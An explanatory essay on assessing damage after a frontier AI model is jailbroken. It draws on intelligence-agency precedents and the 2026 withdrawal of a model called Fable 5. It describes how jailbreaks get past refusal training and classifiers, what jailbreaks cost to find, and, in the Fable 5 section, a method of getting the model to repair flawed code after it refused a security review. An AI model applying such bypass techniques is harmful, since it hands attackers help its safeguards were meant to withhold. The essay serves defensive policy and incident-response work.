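# Estimating the damage after a frontier model jailbreak has been exploited

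## What is a jailbreak, and what does it mean to estimate the damage from one?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models. These models are capable enough in programming, chemistry and biology that some of their help would be dangerous if misused, so developers add safeguards to prevent misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help that the developer meant it to refuse. After an attacker has used one, the developer and the governments concerned need a damage assessment, which is a formal inquiry into who the attacker was, what they compromised and how, and what harm results or may result.

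After a jailbreak, the model still works and nothing is missing, but the attacker has obtained text, such as explanations, code or advice. Estimating the damage means estimating how useful that text was to the person who got it and what that person then did.

### The safeguards and what a jailbreak does to them

Developers combine several safeguards because none is sufficient alone, an approach that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as "defense in depth". Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Access controls limit who may use a model, and account bans remove users whom the developer has caught misusing it. Developers also monitor past usage for patterns of misuse that the other safeguards did not stop.

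Developers rely heavily on classifiers to stop jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts to 4.4%, from 86% on a model with only its built-in safety training. Account bans are also routine. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that its automated safeguards and investigators had identified.

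A jailbreak gets past the safeguards that operate during a conversation by causing the model to answer, the classifier to let the answer through, or both. It does not remove the user's account or, in most cases, the stored record of the conversation. Monitoring can therefore still catch an attacker whom the classifiers missed, and the records it uses supply much of the evidence for a damage assessment. But if the monitoring depends on the same kind of classifier that the jailbreak got past, the worst conversations may sit in the records unflagged.

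A jailbreak can also get past a safeguard without producing anything dangerous. Developers set classifiers to block more than they need to, and Anthropic calls the surplus a "safety margin". For Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic made this margin larger than in any earlier launch, so the classifiers also blocked many requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak that only gets answers to requests in the margin may give an attacker almost nothing they want.

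### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few forbidden requests, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them with a single technique. This difference determines how widely investigators must search when they assess the damage. They can search the records for one kind of request if the jailbreak is narrow, but if it is universal they must consider every dangerous subject in the class, including subjects that the person who reported the technique never tried.

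Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak vary. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, calls a jailbreak universal if it works across many different requests, even in unrelated domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks or chemical weapons. A technique that worked on every harmful cyber request but in no other domain would meet FAR.AI's definition. An assessor who sees a jailbreak described as universal should ask what range of requests the description covers and how often the technique worked.

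FAR.AI also estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak with its automated toolkit. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. The testers found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000. That result holds only for the attacks they ran. Within a week, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who is FAR.AI's chief executive, mentioned in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks. The price matters for estimating damage because it affects how many people are likely to have the technique. If a jailbreak costs $58 to find, others may well have found it before the person who reported it.

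### Found, used, harmful

News of a jailbreak usually means only that somebody has found one. An attacker may not have used it, and any use may not have led to harm. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists jailbreaks among vulnerabilities, and has separate categories for threats, such as the actors who might exploit a flaw, and for model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Serious damage requires a vulnerability, somebody willing to exploit it, and a capability that can cause the damage. The brief also distinguishes reportable incidents from "precursor events" such as near misses. A jailbreak that only researchers have used seems to belong with the near misses.

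The jailbreak that led the US government to force Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was a finding of this sort, reported by researchers at Amazon. As evidence of hostile use, by contrast, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their operations. These reports are grounds for believing that hostile use has occurred, but they don't show how much the users gained or whether any attack succeeded because of it.

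Much can go wrong for an attacker between using a model and causing harm. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using AI to run its intrusions. The group was professional and well resourced, but according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, investigators confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets.

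Not all misuse involves a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted over eight months in seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. A model gives anyone much of the help a fraudster wants, such as fluent letters or translation. A damage assessment for a jailbreak has to exclude such help, or it will attribute to the jailbreak things that the safeguards were never meant to prevent.

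### Output, uplift and harm

Public argument about a jailbreak tends to conflate three quantities that can differ enormously in size. The output is what the model produced. The uplift is the difference between what the attacker can do with the jailbroken model and what they could have done without it. The harm is what happened to other people as a result. In the dispute over Fable 5, US officials heard that researchers had extracted information useful for cyberattacks, and Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Both claims can be true, because the first is about output and the second is about uplift. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers have an incentive to understate severity, since a successful universal jailbreak hurts their reputation, so it helps to check which quantity a company has chosen to discuss.

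Two invented cases show how far output and uplift can come apart.

Suppose a gang of amateur extortionists gets a model to produce four hundred pages over a month: accounts of old software flaws, working scripts, and advice on choosing victims. The safeguards should have blocked all of it, but it is also all available in free tools. With those tools alone, the gang would have had a 30% chance of breaking into any one poorly maintained network. With the model's help, the chance is 31%, so four hundred pages of output gave an uplift of only one percentage point.

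An experienced team has spent six months on an attack against an industrial control system, and the attack fails for a reason nobody on the team understands. A jailbroken model identifies the mistake in a single six-line answer. No other tool or model available to the team could have found it. The team's chance of success rises from 5% to 60%.

An assessor who counted pages would rank these cases in the wrong order. Ranking them by harm could also give the wrong order. Suppose the gang attacks a hundred networks and breaks into 31, while the police arrest the expert team before it acts. The gang has done serious harm, but on these figures it would have broken into about 30 anyway, so the jailbreak accounts for roughly one. The expert team has done no harm, but its six lines are still the more alarming loss, particularly if somebody else has a copy.

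Uplift can mean a higher chance of success, time saved, or the ability of a small group to attack many more targets at once. It also depends on the quality of the model's output. In a draft framework for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic points out that the gain shrinks if only some of the model's answers work and it takes an expert to tell which, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

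### The baseline, the exposure window and the tiers of evidence

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model and a baseline, which is what they could have done with the other tools, models and information available at the time. Anthropic's framework illustrates the importance of the baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when (by assumption) no other tool could, it would have given the attacker a new capability. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, when every scanner detects it, the capability gain would be zero.

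The framework measures the attacker's gain against the tools available when somebody assesses the jailbreak. That suits a developer deciding how urgently to fix a flaw, but a damage assessment needs to use the tools available when the attacker received the help. Today's scanners can detect Log4Shell, so a comparison with them would make it seem that a model that found the flaw for an attacker in December 2021 had given no help, when it had given a great deal.

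The baseline should also include other jailbreakable models and open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run them unobserved. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several. If an equally capable but poorly guarded model was available at the time, jailbreaking the well-guarded one added little to the damage.

The exposure window is the time from the first possible use of the jailbreak to the moment it stopped working. It normally starts before anyone reports the technique, and without better evidence an assessor has to date it from the release of the model or of the version that first had the weakness. The window for Fable 5 is short because Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and suspended access on 12 June. A jailbreak of a model that has been available for a year could have worked for most of that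 year.

The end of the window can be unclear. Anthropic's repair for Fable 5 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so the window is nearly closed for that technique, but this figure does not show whether variants still work. Anyone who obtained a useful answer while the window was open also still has it after the window closes.

Within the window, investigators will know some things and suspect others. Three tiers of evidence keep these apart:

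- Confirmed: investigators have seen it in the records.
- Probable: they infer it from the records.
- Possible: they have not ruled it out.

The tiers apply to single claims, not to a whole incident. In the extortion case, the developer might confirm from its records that the gang's account received a working script. If later messages from the account describe an error that only a running script would produce, it is probable that the gang used the script. It remains possible that a second group had the same jailbreak and used it through a customer whose conversations the developer does not store. "Possible" describes the state of the evidence and doesn't imply that a loss is unlikely or small, so the largest loss in an incident may stay in that tier for months.

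### The decisions that wait on the estimate

Patching needs the least information, because a developer that has reproduced a jailbreak and judged it serious can start on a fix without knowing who used it. Anthropic says that for the most severe class, it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. However, the new Fable 5 classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding work, and a developer that patched every minor finding this way would gradually make its model worse for legitimate users.

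Withdrawing a model is far more disruptive than patching it, so the decision should depend heavily on the size of the uplift. When the government forced Fable 5 offline, Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That objection is strong if the uplift was small, but weak if attackers were using the jailbreak to do things that no other tool allowed. CNAS lists steps between a patch and a withdrawal, including wider corrections to the safeguards and restricting access to users with a verified identity.

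The decision to warn victims depends on evidence of use and very little on uplift. A company with an intruder in its network needs to know, whether or not the intruder could have broken in with free tools. The warning also cannot wait for a finished assessment. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, and during that time it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected entities.

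Hardening likely targets can begin on even weaker evidence. If a model has given help with attacking a certain kind of system, the owners of such systems can strengthen them before anyone knows who received the help, and CNAS suggests that governments assist them. A loss that is only "possible" may justify this if the systems are important enough.

Some of these decisions are due within hours and others after weeks, while the evidence comes in slowly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines that assume the impact assessment is complete will produce premature and unreliable reports. It is therefore better to issue a damage assessment in dated versions and mark each claim with its tier. An official who must act on the first version can then see how much of it is based on records and how much on a lack of records.

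## How do intelligence agencies assess damage after secrets are lost?

Intelligence agencies have been estimating the damage from copied information for much longer than AI developers have. When a spy copies a file, the agency still has the original, and it must work out what someone else now knows and can do with that knowledge. The US government has a written standard for such assessments. Parts of two assessments, one on China's nuclear weapons and one on the leaks by Edward Snowden, are public, and both provoked arguments likely to recur after a serious jailbreak.

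### What a damage assessment must contain

The standard for US intelligence agencies is Intelligence Community Directive 732, *Damage Assessments*, which the Director of National Intelligence issued on 27 June 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*. The directive requires agencies to assess the damage whenever they know or suspect that someone has disclosed or compromised classified intelligence in a way that may harm national security.

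The directive requires every assessment to include ten things, lettered a to j. The assessment must identify the compromised intelligence (a), including any sources, methods, equipment, facilities, partnerships or plans, and describe how the compromise happened (b). It must then evaluate the impact (c), taking into account the classification level, the amount of information, how long the compromise lasted, how many organisations have a stake in the information, and how long the affected systems or operations will remain in use. The remaining lifetime can matter a great deal, because details of a satellite that will retire next year are much less useful to an adversary than details of one that will fly for another fifteen years.

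Item d is the estimate of damage, which may be "actual or potential". An assessor can meet this requirement with harm that has happened or harm that could happen, so readers need to check which is meant. Much of the argument over Snowden came from confusion between the two.

Assessors must also identify any foreign involvement, trends in how foreign services operate (e), and the weaknesses in security, staffing or computer systems that made the compromise easier (f). They must judge how likely the information is to reach anyone else, such as a hostile government, and what would follow if it did (g). They must say where more damage may occur unless somebody acts (h) and, where appropriate, recommend ways to prevent a recurrence (i). They must also summarise the findings in a form that helps others limit the damage from future compromises (j).

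None of the ten items explicitly covers what the adversary already knew or could have learned elsewhere, which would be a serious omission in a jailbreak assessment. Assessors may consider these questions under item d, but an agency could apparently comply with the directive and still count everything the adversary obtained as new.

The directive separates a damage assessment from an "equity review", which lists what the adversary may have obtained, who produced it, which agencies have a stake (an "equity") in it, and which activities it could affect. The review contains no analysis or recommendations. A list like this should be quicker to produce than an assessment, and the owner of an exposed operation can learn from it that there may be something to protect. It doesn't show whether the adversary understood, needed or used the information.

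After a jailbreak, the equivalent of an equity review would list the dangerous subjects on which the model gave answers and the kinds of systems and organisations those answers concern. The list is a good basis for warnings, but a developer or government that published it as a damage assessment would have left out the hard part, which is estimating the harm done.

### China's nuclear weapons, 1999

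In the late 1990s a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox investigated China's acquisition of US technology and recommended a damage assessment on nuclear weapons information. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) describes how the agencies did it. In February 1999 the CIA's director, George Tenet, appointed Robert Walpole, the national intelligence officer for strategic and nuclear programmes, to lead the assessment. Walpole's group drew on the CIA, the FBI and several other agencies, and on weapon designers from the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

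The team had no inventory of stolen documents, so it analysed China's weapons programme and looked for places where US information had played a role. Walpole told the team to distinguish between what they knew, what they did not know, what they could not know, what they judged from evidence, and what they speculated from experience. The distinction between "don't know" and "can't know" would also be useful after a jailbreak. Further investigation may reveal what an attacker did with an answer, but searching the developer's records won't recover a conversation that was never stored.

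The team's main conclusion was that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this "probably accelerated" its development of future nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, China had at least basic design information on several modern US reentry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, including the one for the W88 warhead on Trident submarine missiles. The assessors did not know whether China had any blueprints. They thought it more likely that Chinese designers had used the information to guide their own work than to copy American weapons. The information let them concentrate on promising approaches and avoid less promising ones.

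This describes well how information helps people who are already competent. China had tested its first nuclear device in 1964 and had capable designers, and knowing which approaches to drop could save such a team years, even without a usable blueprint. An expert attacker might gain from a jailbroken model in the same way, and an assessor who looked only for complete recipes in the model's answers would miss that gain.

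But the assessors gave no figure for how much time China saved, even after experts from across the government, with access to classified intelligence, had studied the question for about two months. They listed several sources of Chinese progress besides espionage: contact with foreign scientists, conferences and publications, leaks in the media, declassified US documents, and China's own research. They concluded that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined." In the terms used for jailbreaks, they were fairly confident that there had been some uplift but could not say how much.

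The assessors also found that the spying had not led to any apparent modernisation of China's deployed strategic force. This is reassuring about harm up to 1999, but less so about later harm, because weapons programmes take decades. The assessors thought the information could help China put several independently aimed warheads on a future mobile missile. They did not know whether China had passed any of the information to other countries, and noted that China might be less concerned about sharing its older technology now that it had something better.

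Politicians drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Two weeks before the assessment came out, President Clinton said that China had "at best, only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in fifteen years (Congressional Research Service, 2000). Senator Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the assessment had confirmed his worst fears (Los Angeles Times, *Study Finds China Pilfered U.S. Nuclear Secrets*). The two statements are compatible, because Clinton was talking about weapons that China had deployed and Shelby about how far China had penetrated US weapons secrets.

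### The outside panel and the critics of the Cox report

Tenet also asked six outsiders to review the assessment. Admiral David Jeremiah led the panel, which included Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser. According to the Arms Control Association's *Introductory Note From the Damage Assessment Review Panel*, the members read the assessment, questioned the team and discussed it among themselves. They agreed with it, then worked with the team on findings for the public. This kind of review checks the reasoning better than the evidence, since the panel does not appear to have collected any evidence of its own.

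The panel also complained that the intelligence agencies had too few experts and had to pull analysts and linguists off other work to do the assessment. It argued that earlier thefts had mattered less because US research had generally kept the country ahead of anyone using its secrets, and that research cuts were now making such losses "much more significant". The damage from a lost secret therefore depends partly on how fast everyone else is moving. Similarly, an answer that only one AI model can give today may be available from several a few months later, in which case much of the attacker's gain is a head start.

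Cox's committee published its own, more alarming report in May 1999. It stated that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on US ballistic missiles, and that this had saved China years of effort. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, objected that the committee had given readers no means of judging how important the alleged thefts were. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents, wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons. It identified three questions that the committee had failed to address:

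1. What did China obtain beyond what was publicly known?
2. Was that information good enough to let China field new designs without nuclear tests, which it had promised not to conduct?
3. What effect would such weapons have on US security?

The first question is about the baseline, which Directive 732 would later leave out, and the second is about bottlenecks. If an adversary cannot field a new warhead without testing it, more design information may not help the adversary much. Panofsky applied this reasoning to the computer programs that weapon designers use. The programs would add to China's knowledge, but American designers thought China could not field a new weapon with them alone. Panofsky considered stolen information on the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation, almost irrelevant. China had tested such a bomb in 1988 but never deployed it, and the weapon had little military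 value.

The critics make a good case that the Cox committee had not established the size of the loss, but they do not show that the loss was small. They acknowledged that the evidence for the committee's claims might be in the parts that remained classified. Even the intelligence agencies, whose caution Panofsky praised, thought that espionage had probably helped China.

Panofsky's questions adapt easily to a jailbreak. Someone who wants to use a pathogen as a weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and a model's answers help most if information was what that person lacked. Assessors should therefore state what the attacker still had to do after receiving the answers.

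### Snowden and the 1.5 million documents

Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 2013 he gave classified documents to journalists and fled abroad. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) put the number of documents he removed at more than 1.5 million. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 percent of these, or fewer than about 1,500.

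Two parts of the US government reviewed this loss quite differently. The Defense Department went through all 1.5 million documents to determine the greatest damage that could result. By June 2016 it had identified thirteen high-risk issues. Eight of these concerned military capabilities, which the public version of the committee's review does not name. The committee said American troops would be at greater risk in a future conflict if Russia or China had the information.

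The intelligence agencies sorted the documents into three tiers. Tier One held those the media had disclosed in whole or in part. Tier Two held those the media had not disclosed but that, according to forensic analysis, Snowden would have collected along with the Tier One documents. Tier Three presumably held the rest. In late May 2016, nearly three years after the first disclosures, the agencies were still working on Tier One and had no plans to assess the other two tiers.

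The House committee argued that an assessment of so few documents could not be a complete account of the damage. It also complained that the agencies had left out material found in earlier assessments: Snowden's background and motive, whether he was an agent of a foreign intelligence service, and recommendations for improving security. Directive 732 requires assessments to cover foreign involvement and, where appropriate, to include recommendations. If the committee's description is right, the agencies did not meet their own standard within two years of adopting it.

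The agencies may have stopped at Tier One because assessing even those documents took years, and the 1999 panel had already warned how much of analysts' time assessments take. But they had chosen the documents by what journalists found worth publishing, and a hostile government would have different interests. The documents most useful to it might well be among those that no newspaper printed.

### Did Snowden take everything he could reach?

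Critics also objected to the Defense Department's approach. The first version of its assessment was a 39-page document from December 2013, which a newspaper obtained in heavily redacted form. Its best-known line described the scope of the compromised knowledge as "staggering". Rosenzweig (2014), in *How Much Harm Did Snowden Do?*, cautioned that outsiders could hardly judge the harm fairly, and that insiders might also find it difficult, "for converse reasons". Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute was more critical, and made three main objections to the assessment in *The Pentagon report on Snowden's 'grave' threat is gravely overblown* (2014).

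First, officials had assumed that Snowden took every document he had accessed, a number they put at 1.7 million at the time. Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who received the documents, consistently said there were tens of thousands. The official figure was at least fifteen times larger, but Greenwald could only describe what the journalists had received, and Snowden might have copied more than he gave them.

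Sanchez's second objection was that the assessment covered only military material from outside the NSA, while almost everything in the press was about NSA programmes. Politicians were citing the assessment as proof that the disclosures had done harm, but it described what might happen if somebody obtained a different set of documents.

The third was about the word "grave". By executive order, officials may mark a document "top secret" only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage. An assessor who takes the label at face value will find grave damage whenever top secret documents are lost, whatever they contain. But senior intelligence officials had acknowledged that the government classifies far too much.

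Barton Gellman, another journalist who received documents from Snowden and who disclosed that interest, replied to the House committee in the Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. Gellman pointed out that the most senior officials had been careful about the number in public. Michael Flynn, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, had said "we assume that he took" everything within reach. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, had said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded. The committee's press release, *Intelligence Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), refers to an "estimated" 1.5 million documents, but the review itself mostly states as fact what had been a reasonable assumption for planning.

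Gellman also asked what should count as damage. After his reporting revealed that the NSA was intercepting data between the data centres of companies such as Google, the companies encrypted those links, and the NSA probably lost easy access. An agency will count this as damage, but someone who thought the interception improper will count it as a benefit of the leak. Assessors have to make such judgements, but they can state them openly.

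The critics are right to distinguish possible access from theft and potential damage from actual harm. But the Defense Department's review was still worth doing, because a commander whose war plans may be in Moscow needs to know that, even if they probably are not. The review gave an upper limit on the damage, and quoting that limit as an estimate was a mistake. The intelligence agencies' work on Tier One gave something closer to a lower limit, because it covered the losses that were beyond dispute.

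Assuming the worst is also expensive. The committee said the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars mitigating the damage and would eventually spend billions. Presumably, some of that money went toward guarding against the loss of documents Snowden never took. A developer incurs the same kind of cost if it withdraws a model after a jailbreak because of what attackers might have asked it.

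The three tiers of confirmed, probable and possible evidence adapt the intelligence agencies' scheme for classifying lost documents. Tier One held documents that were certainly lost because they had been published, Tier Two held those that forensic analysis showed were likely lost, and Tier Three held the rest, whose loss investigators had not ruled out. The adapted tiers classify claims instead of documents. They should also require the assessor to say something about every tier, which the agencies did not do, because a rough judgement about possible losses, clearly marked as rough, is more useful to an official than none.

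### The rule for hacked defence contractors

In both cases the government was assessing the loss of its own secrets and controlled much of the evidence. After a jailbreak, most of the evidence belongs to a private company. The closest US precedent for that is a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, which applies when hackers break into a defence contractor's computers. The clause, printed in full in the Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), protects sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings.

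A contractor that discovers an incident has several duties:

- It must search for evidence of compromise, and identify the affected computers, servers, data and user accounts. The search must extend to other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached.
- It must report to the department within 72 hours of discovering the incident.
- It must send any malicious software that it isolates to the department's Cyber Crime Center.
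- It must preserve images of all the systems it knows to be affected, which are exact copies of their contents, along with relevant network monitoring data. It must keep these for at least 90 days after the report.
- It must give the department access to further information or equipment if forensic analysts need it.

The department then decides whether to carry out a damage assessment. If it does, the contractor must hand over the preserved material. When the Department of Defense set the 90-day period in 2013, it said this would allow time to request what it would need for an assessment or to decline interest.

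This division of labour is sensible because the contractor knows its own network and the department knows what the stolen drawings would be worth to an enemy. The 72-hour deadline applies to the report, not the damage assessment, so nobody has to estimate the harm before there is evidence. The clause also limits how the government may use a contractor's commercial information. Without that limit, companies might share as little as possible.

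The Department of War's 2026 rewrite of the defence procurement rules, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, keeps the clause. It also states that officials must not treat a reported incident, by itself, as evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate. A similar promise to AI developers might encourage earlier reporting, though it should not protect a company that had ignored an obvious weakness.

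The government's access depends on the contract. The Department of Defense's *DoD damage assessment activities* requires an official to check that the contract contains the clause before starting an assessment. If it doesn't, the assessment may count as a change to the contract. A government that wants a developer's records after a jailbreak would similarly benefit from settling its right to them beforehand.

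The clause would not normally cover a jailbreak of a public AI model, because the attacker extracts dangerous help from the model without touching any defence information. A version for jailbreaks would have to preserve different evidence, most importantly the stored requests and answers, followed by account and payment records. Investigators would also need the exact version of the model and its classifiers, since a developer that patches the safeguards without keeping the old ones may be unable to establish later what they let through. Starting to preserve evidence at discovery may be too late. If a jailbreak had worked for ten months and the developer routinely deleted conversations after one month, nine months of evidence would be gone before the duty to preserve it began.

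### Where the comparison with stolen documents fails

The list of Snowden's documents was finite and their contents were fixed, so the Defense Department could go through all of them. A jailbroken model generates a new answer to each request, and an attacker could make any number of requests, so nobody can review everything the model might have produced. The nearest equivalent is to investigate what the model is capable of, which gives an upper limit on the help a skilled user could have obtained during the exposure window. The gap between this limit and the help attackers actually received could be far larger than the corresponding gap in the Snowden case.

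A model can also adapt its answers to the attacker's circumstances. Chinese designers with stolen information about a US warhead had to work out for themselves how it applied to their own, but a user of a jailbroken model can describe a failed attempt, ask what went wrong and try again. A conversation may therefore be much more useful to the attacker than a document containing the same facts, so an assessor should read it as a whole instead of grading each answer separately.

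A model's answers, however, may be wrong. A secret document normally comes from people who know the subject, and its originator can explain to assessors why it matters. Nobody vouches for a model's answer, so assessors have to test it or have an expert check it. The label problem that Sanchez identified also applies to classifier flags, because classifiers with a wide safety margin flag many harmless requests. Counting flagged conversations as damage would repeat the mistake of measuring harm by the number of documents marked "top secret".

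In some respects AI developers are better placed than the agencies were. If the developer stored a conversation, investigators can read exactly what the attacker received, whereas the assessors in 1999 did not know whether China had blueprints. If some of the answers are missing, investigators can run the model again on the same requests, although it may produce different answers from the ones the attacker saw.

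The victims of a jailbreak are also different. An agency that loses a secret is itself the first victim, because its sources may be in danger and its methods may stop working. A developer whose model is jailbroken loses only some of its reputation. The potential victims are third parties, such as a hospital whose software has a flaw that the model explained, and they may not know that anything has happened. The incentives may therefore differ too. Critics suspected the defence establishment of exaggerating its losses, while a developer has reason to play down the harm, which is one argument for having an outsider review its assessment.

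With these differences in mind, the ten contents of Directive 732 become the following questions.

| Required content | Questions after a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| a. The compromised intelligence | Which dangerous answers did the model give, and on what subjects? What else could the same technique have unlocked? |
| b. The circumstances | Which technique got past which safeguards, on which version of the model, and through which accounts? |
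| c. The impact | How dangerous and how accurate were the answers? How many were there, how long was the exposure window, and how long will the answers remain useful? |
| d. Actual or potential damage | What can the attackers do now that the baseline did not allow? What do they still lack? What harm has happened, and what harm is only possible? |
| e. Foreign involvement | Was a state or an organised group behind the accounts? Do its methods match earlier operations? |
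| f. Systemic weaknesses | Why did the safeguards fail, and why did monitoring not catch the use sooner? Did the developer ignore any warnings? |
| g. Further disclosure | Who else has the technique or the answers, and who might get them next? |
| h. Additional damage without corrective action | Do variants of the technique still work, on this model or on others? Which targets remain exposed to answers that attackers already hold? |
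| i. Recommendations | Which changes to safeguards, access or record-keeping would prevent a recurrence, and what would they cost legitimate users? |
| j. Summary of findings | What can other developers and likely victims learn from the case without learning how to repeat the jailbreak? |

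## How severe is the jailbreak itself?

A developer can test how much dangerous help a jailbreak unlocks before anyone knows who has used it, so this is usually the first judgement available. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about the same technique. Their dispute over Fable 5 prompted CNAS and Anthropic to each propose a way to grade the severity of jailbreaks.

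### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards had to keep the general public from using those abilities.

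According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and internal teams together spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the release, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. Presumably that jailbreak unlocked too little to count as universal.

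Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. Its researchers found another method, and on the evening of Thursday 11 June the company called administration officials to share a report on it. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, and officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

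The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export control powers to bar every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

### What the Amazon researchers found

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's side the next day, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people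 operate a cyberweapon. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

The news outlet Semafor reported another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Any such access would be a separate compromise by a different route and would need its own damage assessment.

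Anthropic argued that the technique had produced very little. On 12 June it said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, already known flaws. It later tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. The report also contained one piece of code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

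Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and was apparently the only outside expert to have done so. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the repairs into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass at all, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

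Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the output in the report, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have produced. Testers have good reason to use known and planted flaws, because they can check the answers, but such flaws are probably easier to find than the ones that made Mythos 5 worth restricting. If the same approach had worked on code with a subtle, unknown flaw, Fable 5 might have found something that Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in the report. Nothing in Moussouris's account supports Sacks's assumption that getting past one safeguard gave access to everything behind it.

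Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that the colleagues who signed an open letter with her had not read the Amazon report. Their letter is therefore evidence that they opposed the policy, but weak evidence about how severe this jailbreak is.

### The return of the model

Within about a week the White House and Anthropic were discussing common benchmarks for future jailbreaks, as *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reports. These would cover how far a technique had bypassed the safeguards, which capabilities it had exposed, and the practical consequences of the breach. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier. According to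 Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

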